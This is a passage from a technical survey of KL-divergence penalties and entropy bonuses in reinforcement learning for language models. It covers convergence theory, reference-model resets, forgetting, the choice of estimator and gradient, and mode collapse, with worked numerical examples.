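This guarantee is much better than earlier ones for the regularised method, but worse than the exp(−Δηt) proved without regularisation. With Δ = 0.1, η = 0.4 and 400 updates, the expressions are about 0.02 with regularisation and 0.0000001 without. So if the gradients are exact and the goal is the best policy, there is little reason to add an entropy bonus to natural policy gradient. Ordinary policy gradient has more to gain, because the bonus can move it off a plateau.

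A penalty towards the previous policy needs no such schedule, and resetting a fixed reference partway through a long run has a similar effect.

### From tables to neural networks

Most of these proofs assume that the policy stores a separate logit for every action in every state. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update for one state also changes the policy in others.

Some recent proofs allow limited sharing of parameters between states. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) studies policies whose log probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, with continuous states and actions. The main difficulty is keeping the constant in the gradient-dominance inequality from shrinking to zero. For tabular policies, a minimum probability for each action is enough. The paper instead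 uses features for which the KL penalty grows without limit as the weights grow. Because training only improves the objective, the weights can't become arbitrarily large, and the constant stays positive.

This proves linear convergence for some useful sets of features, including trigonometric functions, but not for every reasonable choice. The proof also assumes that the features can represent the regularised value of every action exactly, up to a constant that may differ between states, that the values are known exactly, and that the updates are infinitely small.

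*Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Linear Function Approximation* (Cayci, He and Srikant, 2021) allows imperfect features, and its method converges only down to an error floor set by how poor those features are. The proof relies on every action keeping a probability of at least exp(−2R/β)/|A|, where R is the paper's limit on each update. With R = 1, β = 0.1 and four actions, that minimum is about one in two billion, which is enough for the proof, but an agent would almost never try an action with that probability.

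Real training also has to estimate values and gradients. Cen and colleagues showed that natural policy gradient converges at the same rate with inexact values until it reaches an error floor proportional to the estimation error. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces*, studied how often a critic, which learns the values, must be updated for each policy update. With continuous actions, one critic update per policy update may not be enough to keep training stable. They proved that training is stable if the number of critic updates per policy update grows logarithmically during training. If that number grows in proportion to the number of policy updates so far, training converges linearly, under a further assumption about which states the policies visit. They used linear features because convergence proofs for deep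 networks were lacking even in supervised learning.

Sampling also makes plateaus worse. If the best action has a probability of 0.004, a batch of 64 samples misses it 77% of the time. An exact gradient would still raise its probability slightly, but a batch that misses the action contains no direct evidence that it is good. An entropy bonus can still make the action more likely, though it does the same for bad actions that are equally rare.

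The proofs for many-step problems also assume that training can start in any state. Mei and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails and policy gradient settles on a suboptimal policy. A game that always starts from the same position violates the assumption, and the agent may never reach the states where it has most to learn. The theory also uses much smaller step sizes than practitioners would choose. For unregularised policy gradient with H = 10, Mei and colleagues' theorem uses a step size of 0.000125, and its error bound contains a factor of H⁶, or one million.

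Zhao and colleagues' single-decision setting fits language models better than Liu's formula does. Liu's formula counts the samples needed to learn where actions lead, but for a language model this is already known, because each token is added to the end of the text. The unknown is which answers earn a reward, which matches Zhao and colleagues' setting if the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. They suggest that KL regularisation may help to explain why large models improve after only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. But those models also start from extensive pretraining, which makes good answers much easier to find, and many recent RLVR recipes train successfully with no KL penalty towards a reference model.

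## What does a penalty toward the starting model preserve, and what does it hold back?

A penalty toward the starting model preserves that model's preferences among answers that earn the same reward. In RLVR the program usually checks only the final result, so a clear solution and a garbled one can earn the same reward. If the starting model writes the clear version a thousand times as often, the KL-regularised optimum keeps that ratio. The starting model therefore supplies fluency and variety that the reward does not measure, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a language prior.

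The optimum keeps bad habits in the same way, such as a preference for a clumsy method that reaches the right answer. It can also keep outright mistakes if the penalty is strong. Suppose a wrong answer starts out a million times as likely as the right one. If the wrong answer earns a reward of 0 and the right one earns 1, they are equally likely at the optimum when β is about 0.07, and the right answer dominates only when β is well below that.

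Many recent recipes set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 or less. At the optimum, a penalty this weak leaves almost none of the mistakes that the reward can detect. The dispute is mostly about how the penalty affects training before the policy reaches that optimum.

### The case for dropping it

*DAPO* (2025) removes the KL term altogether. It argues that RLHF tries to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas learning to reason at length changes the model so much that the restriction is unnecessary. The method raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. But the paper's breakdown of the gain covers five other changes and does not test removing the KL term separately. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, followed DAPO in omitting the term.

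A model can in principle become highly accurate without moving far from its starting point. If the starting model is right once in a thousand tries, a policy that gives only its right answers, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL of log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.007, which is negligible next to a reward of 1. Real training also changes the length, wording and method of the answers. If a 10,000-token answer diverges by an average of 0.05 per token, its KL is 500, and the penalty is 0.5 at β = 0.001 and 50 at β = 0.1.

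In an experiment in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO with β = 0.001 preserved the model's accuracy, while β = 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points. The stronger penalty also produced the text that was easiest for the starting model to predict, which is the penalty's intended effect.

### The case for keeping it

Some runs collapse without a KL term. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and video, to answer questions about the layout of rooms. Training easily collapsed at β = 0, and β = 0.0001 prevented it. With the penalty, the two-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 23.3% to 35.4%. The evidence for the collapse is thin, consisting of one pair of curves that show the reward for correctly formatted answers. Liao and colleagues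 suggest that the problem may be specific to spatial reasoning.

It is surprising that so small a coefficient matters, because the exact penalty adds only 0.0014 to the adjusted reward of an answer that has become a million times rarer than it was under the reference. The effect may come from the usual way of estimating the KL divergence. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, this estimate can produce very large gradients for tokens that the policy has made very unlikely.

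*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) found a larger effect under sparse reward. Small transformers had to reverse a sequence of binary tokens and received a reward only if the whole output was right. GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) got 14.5% of seven-token sequences wrong, compared with 66.6% without the penalty. For ten tokens, the error was 50.4% with the penalty and above 95% without it. However, the reference was the policy that had generated the current batch, and the networks started untrained, with no skills to preserve. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves in each round of updates, but provides little evidence about staying near a starting model.

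NVIDIA's ProRL project kept a penalty toward a reference model while training a small model for much longer than usual. The follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. The project started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write long, coherent reasoning. In the report's comparison, adding a KL term with β = 0.0001 to GRPO reduced entropy collapse, but so did DAPO's clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus. The final recipe combined the KL term with DAPO's clipping, so the final scores don't isolate the penalty's effect.

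### Variety and accuracy in a planning problem

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in a setting simple enough to allow proofs. A model must write a path through a network of nodes from a given start to a given target, and it earns a reward of 1 if the path is valid. The theory assumes that the model's choice of next node depends only on the target and the current node.

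Suppose the model has learned to avoid every wrong turn, and several next nodes are equally good. Every path then earns the same reward, so only random drift changes the policy. Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from an even spread over the good nodes to the policy never falls on average. The variety of paths therefore tends to keep shrinking after accuracy reaches 100%.

With a KL penalty, training can settle only where each possible next node has either probability zero or the probability given by the formula for the regularised optimum, where a node's reward is its chance of leading to a valid path. The penalty keeps a good node that the starting model rarely chooses from becoming arbitrarily rare, but it also limits how common that node can become. If the only good node starts at 1% and a bad one has the other 99%, the good one reaches 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

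In experiments, a one-layer transformer was trained to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph. Without the penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on new pairs declined as training continued. It eventually produced only one path per pair, even when sampled 100 times. Stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable and hinders training when the model is weak. That could explain part of the dispute, because DAPO started from a base model and NVIDIA started from one that had already learned to reason. It doesn't explain Liao and colleagues' result, because their starting model did worse when asked to reason step by step, yet still needed the penalty.

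### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA's researchers tried to keep the benefits of the penalty without tying the model permanently to its starting point. Their method, the reference reset, works as follows:

1. Training begins with a penalty toward the starting model. As the policy improves, it moves away and the KL term grows.
2. The KL term comes to dominate the loss. It cancels more of the push from the reward, and the policy updates shrink.
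3. The developers replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, so the KL divergence drops to about zero.
4. They also clear the optimiser's state, which for AdamW consists of running averages of past gradients. Those averages still reflect the old objective.
5. Training resumes, and the developers repeat the procedure when progress stalls again.

In practice they reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first of their eight runs without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the other settings unchanged, validation scores continued to rise. Over the whole programme, which took about 16,000 GPU hours, average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

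This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but not that it works because of the new reference. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and between later runs the researchers added data, penalised answers that failed to end properly and doubled the number of samples per problem.

Theory gives a separate reason to expect resets to help. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients, ordinary policy gradient makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, although the average reward rises throughout. This "coverage collapse" is an extreme version of the plateau in Mei and colleagues' three-action example.

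A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent the exponential slowdown. To let the policy get within ε of the highest reward, β can't be much larger than ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until most of the damage is done. At β = 0.01, for example, an answer whose probability has fallen from one in six to one in a million gains only 0.12 in adjusted reward. Periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy allows a much stronger penalty, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the slowdown, for models that train only a final layer on top of frozen features. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which aimed to limit reward hacking, also found that resets did better in RLHF than either a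 fixed or a gradually weakened penalty.

Resetting the reference to the latest snapshot removes the penalty's limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. With a fixed reference and rewards between 0 and 1, any policy that matches or beats the starting model on the penalised objective has a KL divergence from it of at most 1/β. After a reset, this bound applies only to the divergence from the latest snapshot, so the policy can move arbitrarily far from the original over many resets. An answer that becomes rare in one stage is also rare in the next reference, so the penalty then helps to keep it rare.

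NVIDIA gave up little, because the original limit on KL divergence hardly restricted the model. At β = 0.0001 it was 10,000, or more than 1 per token for an 8,000-token answer. The loss matters more for developers who use a strong penalty to keep the model recognisably the same.

### Forgetting old skills

A model that learns a new task can lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) linked this loss to KL divergence from the starting model. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with GRPO and some with supervised fine-tuning. They tested these models on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less.

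Forward KL from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting best. A quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.71 for the language models and 0.96 for a small network trained to classify digits as odd or even. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage came from staying close to the starting model rather than from the algorithm itself.

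Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can come from anywhere. They also proved that an idealised policy gradient finds the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. Ordinary softmax policy gradient comes only fairly close. In the three-answer example, it approaches a reverse KL of 1.20, while the minimum is 0.92. Supervised training on examples of answer C alone would lead to 2.30.

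None of these GRPO runs used a KL penalty, so the study shows that reinforcement learning can cause little forgetting without one. It does not establish whether adding one would help.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting was less consistent in later tests. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52 across all models, methods and datasets (an R² of only 0.27). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear association for evolutionary strategies, which train a model by testing random changes to its parameters, but none for GRPO with a KL penalty. The penalty probably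 kept the divergence in the GRPO runs within a narrow range, which would make any correlation harder to detect.

A more direct test is to remove the penalty and see whether the model forgets more. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran this test with GRPO on a series of visual tasks. Results were slightly better with the penalty, but every difference was under three points and smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty may therefore have a small effect, but it doesn't explain most of GRPO's resistance to forgetting.

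The penalty can fail to preserve old skills, partly because training normally calculates it only on prompts from the new task. A model trained on mathematics can stay close to its old behaviour on those problems while its translations get worse. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence measured on the old task's text limits the loss in average reward on that task. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits this loss to √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 per answer guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. But developers often no longer have the old data, or can't use it for privacy reasons.

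*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* reaches a more favourable conclusion in theory. Reverse-KL training toward a target that includes the old behaviour retains that behaviour, as does supervised training with old examples mixed into the data. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes it. The theorem assumes that the target contains the behaviour the developer wants to keep, and a penalty calculated only on new prompts doesn't ensure that it does.

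### What recent open models do

Developers of open models haven't settled on one approach to the KL penalty. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek kept a KL term in GRPO but varied its strength by subject, because it found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. DeepSeek also combined reasoning, agent and alignment training in a single stage to avoid the forgetting that often follows separate stages, so it didn't rely on the KL term alone to preserve old skills.

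*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, dropped the penalty because the policy and a reference model didn't both fit in the memory of its two H100 GPUs.

Training without an explicit KL term can still be regularised. Huang, Jiang and colleagues showed that the training method of earlier Kimi models contains an implicit KL penalty toward a recent policy, so such a method can behave much like one that resets its reference very often.

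## Does it matter how the KL penalty is computed?

How a program computes the KL penalty can change the policy that training converges to, and one plausible version has no regularising effect. The differences are small while the policy stays close to the reference and grow as it moves away.

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so training programs estimate the divergence from sampled answers.

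### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to do this. For a sampled answer a, let r = π_ref(a)/π(a) (not the reward here). The estimators are

```
k1 = −log r
k2 = ½ · (log r)²
k3 = r − 1 − log r
```

k1 applies the definition of reverse KL to a single sample. It is right on average, but single values can be negative although the divergence never is. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over samples from the policy, r averages 1, so the extra term leaves the average unchanged while cancelling much of k1's fluctuation.

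Suppose the policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each with probability 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.193.

| | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (probability 0.8) | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Second answer (probability 0.2) | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average | 1 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.555 | 0.124 | 0.195 |

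k3 looks like the best choice, with the right average and about a third of k1's spread. Schulman found a much bigger advantage for two normal distributions that were very close together. At a true KL of 0.005, k1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value and k3's was 1.4 times. At a true KL of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7.

Schulman proposed k3 for measuring the divergence, which researchers often track as a diagnostic. GRPO later used k3 directly in the training loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this was a mistake, because a good estimate of a quantity does not necessarily have a good gradient.

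### Right value, wrong gradient

Changing a policy's parameters affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each answer, and it changes how often each answer appears:

```
∇E[ k(a) ] = E[ ∇k(a) ] + E[ k(a) · ∇log π(a) ]
```

If k is in the loss, automatic differentiation gives only the first term, because it leaves out how changing the policy changes the samples. If the program subtracts k from the reward as a fixed number, the policy gradient gives only the second term.

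For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π(a), which is always zero. The whole gradient is in the second term, so k1 works in the reward and does nothing useful in the loss. The table shows the result for five combinations, assuming fresh samples from the current policy. The last column is the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the first answer's logit. When it is positive, training lowers this logit and moves the policy back towards the reference.

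| Estimator and placement | Multiplier of ∇log π(a) | Average gradient | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | −log r | reverse KL | 0.222 |
| k2 in loss | −log r | reverse KL | 0.222 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − r | forward KL | 0.300 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | zero | 0 |
| k3 in reward | r − 1 − log r | reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.078 |

k2 has the wrong average value but the right gradient, while k3 in the loss has the right value and the gradient of a different divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call k3's regularising effect incidental. It comes entirely from the added r − 1, which was there only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average estimate at 0.193 but double the gradient to 0.600.

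The negative number for k3 in the reward means the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. k3 is largest for the second answer, which has become rarer than it was under the reference. Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore penalises that answer most and makes it even rarer.

With k3 in the loss, training moves towards the optimum for a forward KL penalty. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a problem with 100 actions. When β is small, that optimum can give wrong answers far more probability than the optimum for reverse KL does, as in the three-answer example.

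The two methods can also weight a single sample very differently. If an answer has become 100 times more likely than under the reference, the multiplier is 4.6 for k1 in the reward but 0.99 for k3 in the loss, which can never exceed 1. If the answer has become 100 times rarer, the multipliers are −4.6 and −99. At a million times rarer, k3 in the loss pushes the answer's probability up with a weight of 100 even at β = 0.0001, the coefficient in Liao and colleagues' visual-spatial runs. The policy seldom samples such answers, so the average pull stays moderate, but it comes from infrequent, very large updates.

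### What happens in real training runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using RLOO with fresh samples for each update and the starting model as the reference. They tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in reward | stable |
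| k3 in loss | stable |
| k1 in loss | unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at β = 1 |
| k3 in reward | partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |

The collapses are consistent with the negative gradient in the two-answer example. The instability of k1 in the loss is harder to explain because its average gradient is zero, but it still adds noise to every update, in proportion to β. Liu and colleagues saw no such instability with a smaller Qwen model at β = 0.5, where their run with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty.

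Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not cover. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

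These are relative improvements, so a 6.2% gain on a score of 50% would be about three points. Both models improve, but one benefits mainly inside the training domain and the other mainly outside it.

According to the two-part formula, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss should give the right gradient, and in the two-answer example −0.078 and 0.300 do add up to 0.222. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at β = 0.1. Using k3 in both places beat using it in the loss alone and gave the best results on science, while k1 in the reward gave the best results on mathematics. This is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

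These results don't establish that reverse KL is the better penalty. Shah and colleagues compared configurations at equal β, but the same β may not restrain the model equally in each. Raising β lowered scores in both stable configurations, so k1 may have scored higher partly because it restrained the model less. On a separate code-reasoning task, training with no penalty did best.

Tang and Munos compared runs at equal divergence instead. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, putting k3 in the loss gave about the same training reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. The choice mattered much more when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The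 correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

*What Broke & Why* advises putting the penalty in the reward, because k3 in the loss "barely regularizes despite a reasonable β". The advice is sound, but the reason is overstated. In Liu and colleagues' runs at β = 0.5, k3 in the loss clearly limited the policy's drift from the reference, though k2 limited it more and gave steadier rewards. They also report that NVIDIA's ProRL, the project that reset its reference model, used k2 in the loss.

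### Samples from an older policy

All these gradients assume that the current policy generated the samples. But when a program reuses a batch, or keeps generating answers while it trains, the samples come from a slightly older policy, π_old.

Suppose the program sampled a batch when the policy still matched the reference at (0.5, 0.5), and the policy has since moved to (0.8, 0.2). The second answer now appears too often in the batch for the current policy. As a result, the average of k3 is 0.339 instead of 0.193, and its gradient when used as a loss is 0.638 instead of 0.300. The average of k1 is −0.223, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative.

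The usual correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, w = π(a)/π_old(a), which is 1.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. PPO already applies this ratio to the advantage, so a penalty in the reward is corrected too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's separate KL term lacks this weight, and they correct the term to w · k3.

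The correction also fixes k3's gradient if the program differentiates through w as well as k3. Differentiating w adds the missing sampling term, so the gradient in the example becomes 0.222, the reverse-KL value. If the program treats w as a constant, the correction only fixes the mix of samples, and the gradient is still the forward-KL one, 0.300. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), k2's gradient is also biased on old samples, though generally less than those of k1 and k3.

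The full method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues beat DAPO by up to six percentage points on AIME problems. Besides correcting the KL term, it changed the clipping and regularly updated the reference policy, so this gain doesn't measure the value of the KL correction.

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of stale samples by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with samples from a policy up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. At β = 0.005, training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but became unstable with the other two combinations or with no penalty. A penalty with an imperfect gradient can evidently still help when the samples are old.

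### Tokens and whole answers

The KL divergence between whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers the policy writes. Many programs therefore add up a separate loss for each token. The total has the right value, but its gradient omits the effect that the choice of an early token has on the divergences at later tokens.

Suppose a model can open an answer in two ways, and the policy and the reference both choose each opening half the time. They agree on every token after the first opening, but after the second their KL divergence totals 2. A token-level loss pulls those later tokens back towards the reference but has no effect on the choice of opening. A whole-answer penalty at β = 0.1 also subtracts 0.2 from the reward of the second opening, so the policy learns to use it less. A3C's entropy term differs in the same way from algorithms that count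 future entropy as reward.

For k1 in the reward, the two gradients are

```
token level:   Σ_t  log( π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t) ) · ∇log π(y_t)
whole answer:  Σ_t  [ Σ_{s ≥ t} log( π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s) ) ] · ∇log π(y_t)
```

where y_t is the token at position t and each probability depends on the text before it. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, whole-answer gradients reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss, especially with techniques to reduce noise. Shah and colleagues' comparison also mixes the two levels, since k1 in the reward penalises later divergence and k3 in the loss does not. That may account for part of the difference in scores.

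Whole-answer estimates are noisier because they combine many tokens. k3 is affected most because it contains the ratio r itself, not only its logarithm. If every token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the reference, r for the whole answer is about 17,000, while its logarithm is only 9.8. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 was unstable for whole answers and k2 was stable, in language models that generate text by gradually filling in missing tokens. The importance weights for old samples are also noisy when computed over whole answers, so programs normally use one weight per token even when the penalty covers the whole answer, which makes the correction only approximate.

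Another way to reduce noise is to sum exactly over the possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled one. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) develops an estimator of this kind. The exact sum takes more memory because it requires storing a next-token distribution for every generated token, which can mean 100,000 numbers instead of one (*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, 2026). Keeping only the most likely tokens takes less memory, but the sum is no longer exact.

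### Reading a published KL coefficient

A coefficient of zero means that a run had no explicit penalty for moving away from a reference model, though clipping may still have limited each update. Within a single recipe, a larger coefficient normally means a stronger pull towards the reference, but coefficients from different recipes are hard to compare, even when the reference model is the same. For example, at β = 0.1, k1 in the reward restrains the policy, k1 in the loss only adds noise, and k3 in the reward can make the model collapse. Training libraries such as VeRL and OpenRLHF let users choose both the estimator and its position, so you can't tell from the library alone which were used.

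GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but it doesn't divide a KL penalty in the loss. If a model solves a problem half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the weight of the reward and β = 0.001 acts like 0.0005. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the same β acts like 0.0003. The penalty is therefore weaker, relative to the reward, on problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

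The KL divergence measured at the end of training is a better guide to how far a model has moved. To compare it between papers, a reader needs to know its direction, the prompts used and whether it is per token or per answer.

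## Can a perfectly solved regularised objective still produce a narrow policy?

A perfectly solved regularised objective can still produce a policy that gives almost the same answer every time, because the optimum itself can be that narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is the normal outcome under common settings. In such cases, a better training algorithm would only reach the narrow policy sooner.

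### The ratio between two answers

Write the formula for the regularised optimum for two answers, a and b, and divide one by the other. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

```
log( π*(a) / π*(b) )  =  log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) )  +  ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β
```

The ratio of two answers' probabilities under the optimal policy depends only on their ratio under the reference policy and their reward difference divided by β. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, but one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.001, the reward difference divided by β is 100, so the optimal policy makes the better answer more likely by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score, so at this β nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring text and those that score almost as high. An entropy bonus has the same effect, because it is equivalent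 to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero at every β, so B stays three times as common as C in the three-answer example, even as lowering β gets rid of the wrong answer, A.

When the rarer answer has the higher reward, which answer is more likely depends on β. If C's reward were 1.1 instead of 1, B and C would be equally likely at β = 0.1/log 3, or about 0.09. At β = 1, B would still be 2.7 times as likely as C, and at β = 0.01, C would be about 7,000 times as likely as B. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small problem with 100 possible tokens. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.13, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

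Whether the equal-reward case counts as collapse is debatable. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and a policy that prefers one right answer by a million to one fails that test. But the starting model already had that preference, and the optimum doesn't strengthen it. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum also makes a right answer at least as likely on every problem as it was before training. Its pass@k therefore can't be lower than the starting model's for any k, so a drop in pass@k on the training problems must have another cause.

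### Does forward KL preserve more variety?

According to a common rule, minimising reverse KL makes a model settle on one peak (or mode) of a target distribution, while minimising forward KL makes it cover them all. The rule holds when the model is too simple to match the target. Suppose the target has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single bell curve. Forward KL is lowest for a curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.2, which covers both peaks but is highest in the nearly empty gap between them. Reverse KL is lowest for a curve that sits on one peak. Ignoring half the target gives this curve a reverse KL of about log 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the wide curve.

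A flexible model can match both peaks. Both divergences are then zero for the same policy, so minimising either one leads to that policy. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that had a separate probability for each token, which recovered both peaks whichever divergence they minimised.

The rule also doesn't carry over to penalties. Training with a reverse KL penalty amounts to minimising the reverse KL to the regularised optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues proved that a forward KL penalty has no such equivalent, because in general its gradient isn't the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Its optimum, β · π_ref(a) / (λ − r(a)), gives the ratio

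```
π(a) / π(b)  =  ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · ( λ − r(b) ) / ( λ − r(a) )
```

With equal rewards the last factor is 1, so B is again three times as common as C. Reward differences matter less than under reverse KL. If two answers are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 favours the better one by about 200 to 1, rather than 10⁴³ to 1. The policy still gives the better answer 99.5% of the time.

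With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy can also favour answers that the reference never gives, if their reward is higher than that of any answer the reference can give. Suppose the reference always gives an answer with reward 0, and some other answer has reward 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the other answer 90% of the time. But a policy that starts from the reference would never sample that answer, so ordinary training wouldn't find this optimum.

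### A guarantee of non-zero probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, both with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The paper claims that regularisation prevents collapse, based on a theorem that every answer the reference can give has a non-zero probability at the optimum. That probability can still be negligible, so the theorem is compatible with the ratio result.

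For a KL penalty of strength β combined with an entropy bonus of strength η, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum

```
π*(a)  ∝  π_ref(a)^( β/(β+η) ) · exp( r(a) / (β+η) )
```

The adversarial training paper sets both coefficients to 0.01. If two actions are equally likely under the reference and one is worth 1 less than the other, its probability is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so in practice the model would never choose it. The paper notes that the policy concentrates on the best actions as the regularisation weakens.

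Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty makes the probabilities of equally good answers more even, because the exponent on π_ref in the formula is then below 1. If the two coefficients were equal, B would be only 1.7 times as common as C. In a real language model, however, the bonus also raises the probability of the many implausible tokens at each position.

### The case against reverse KL

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target is sound and that reverse KL is the problem. As β falls, with rewards of 0 and 1, the regularised optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right ones kept in their original proportions. If a network can't match this exactly, reverse KL makes it give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones.

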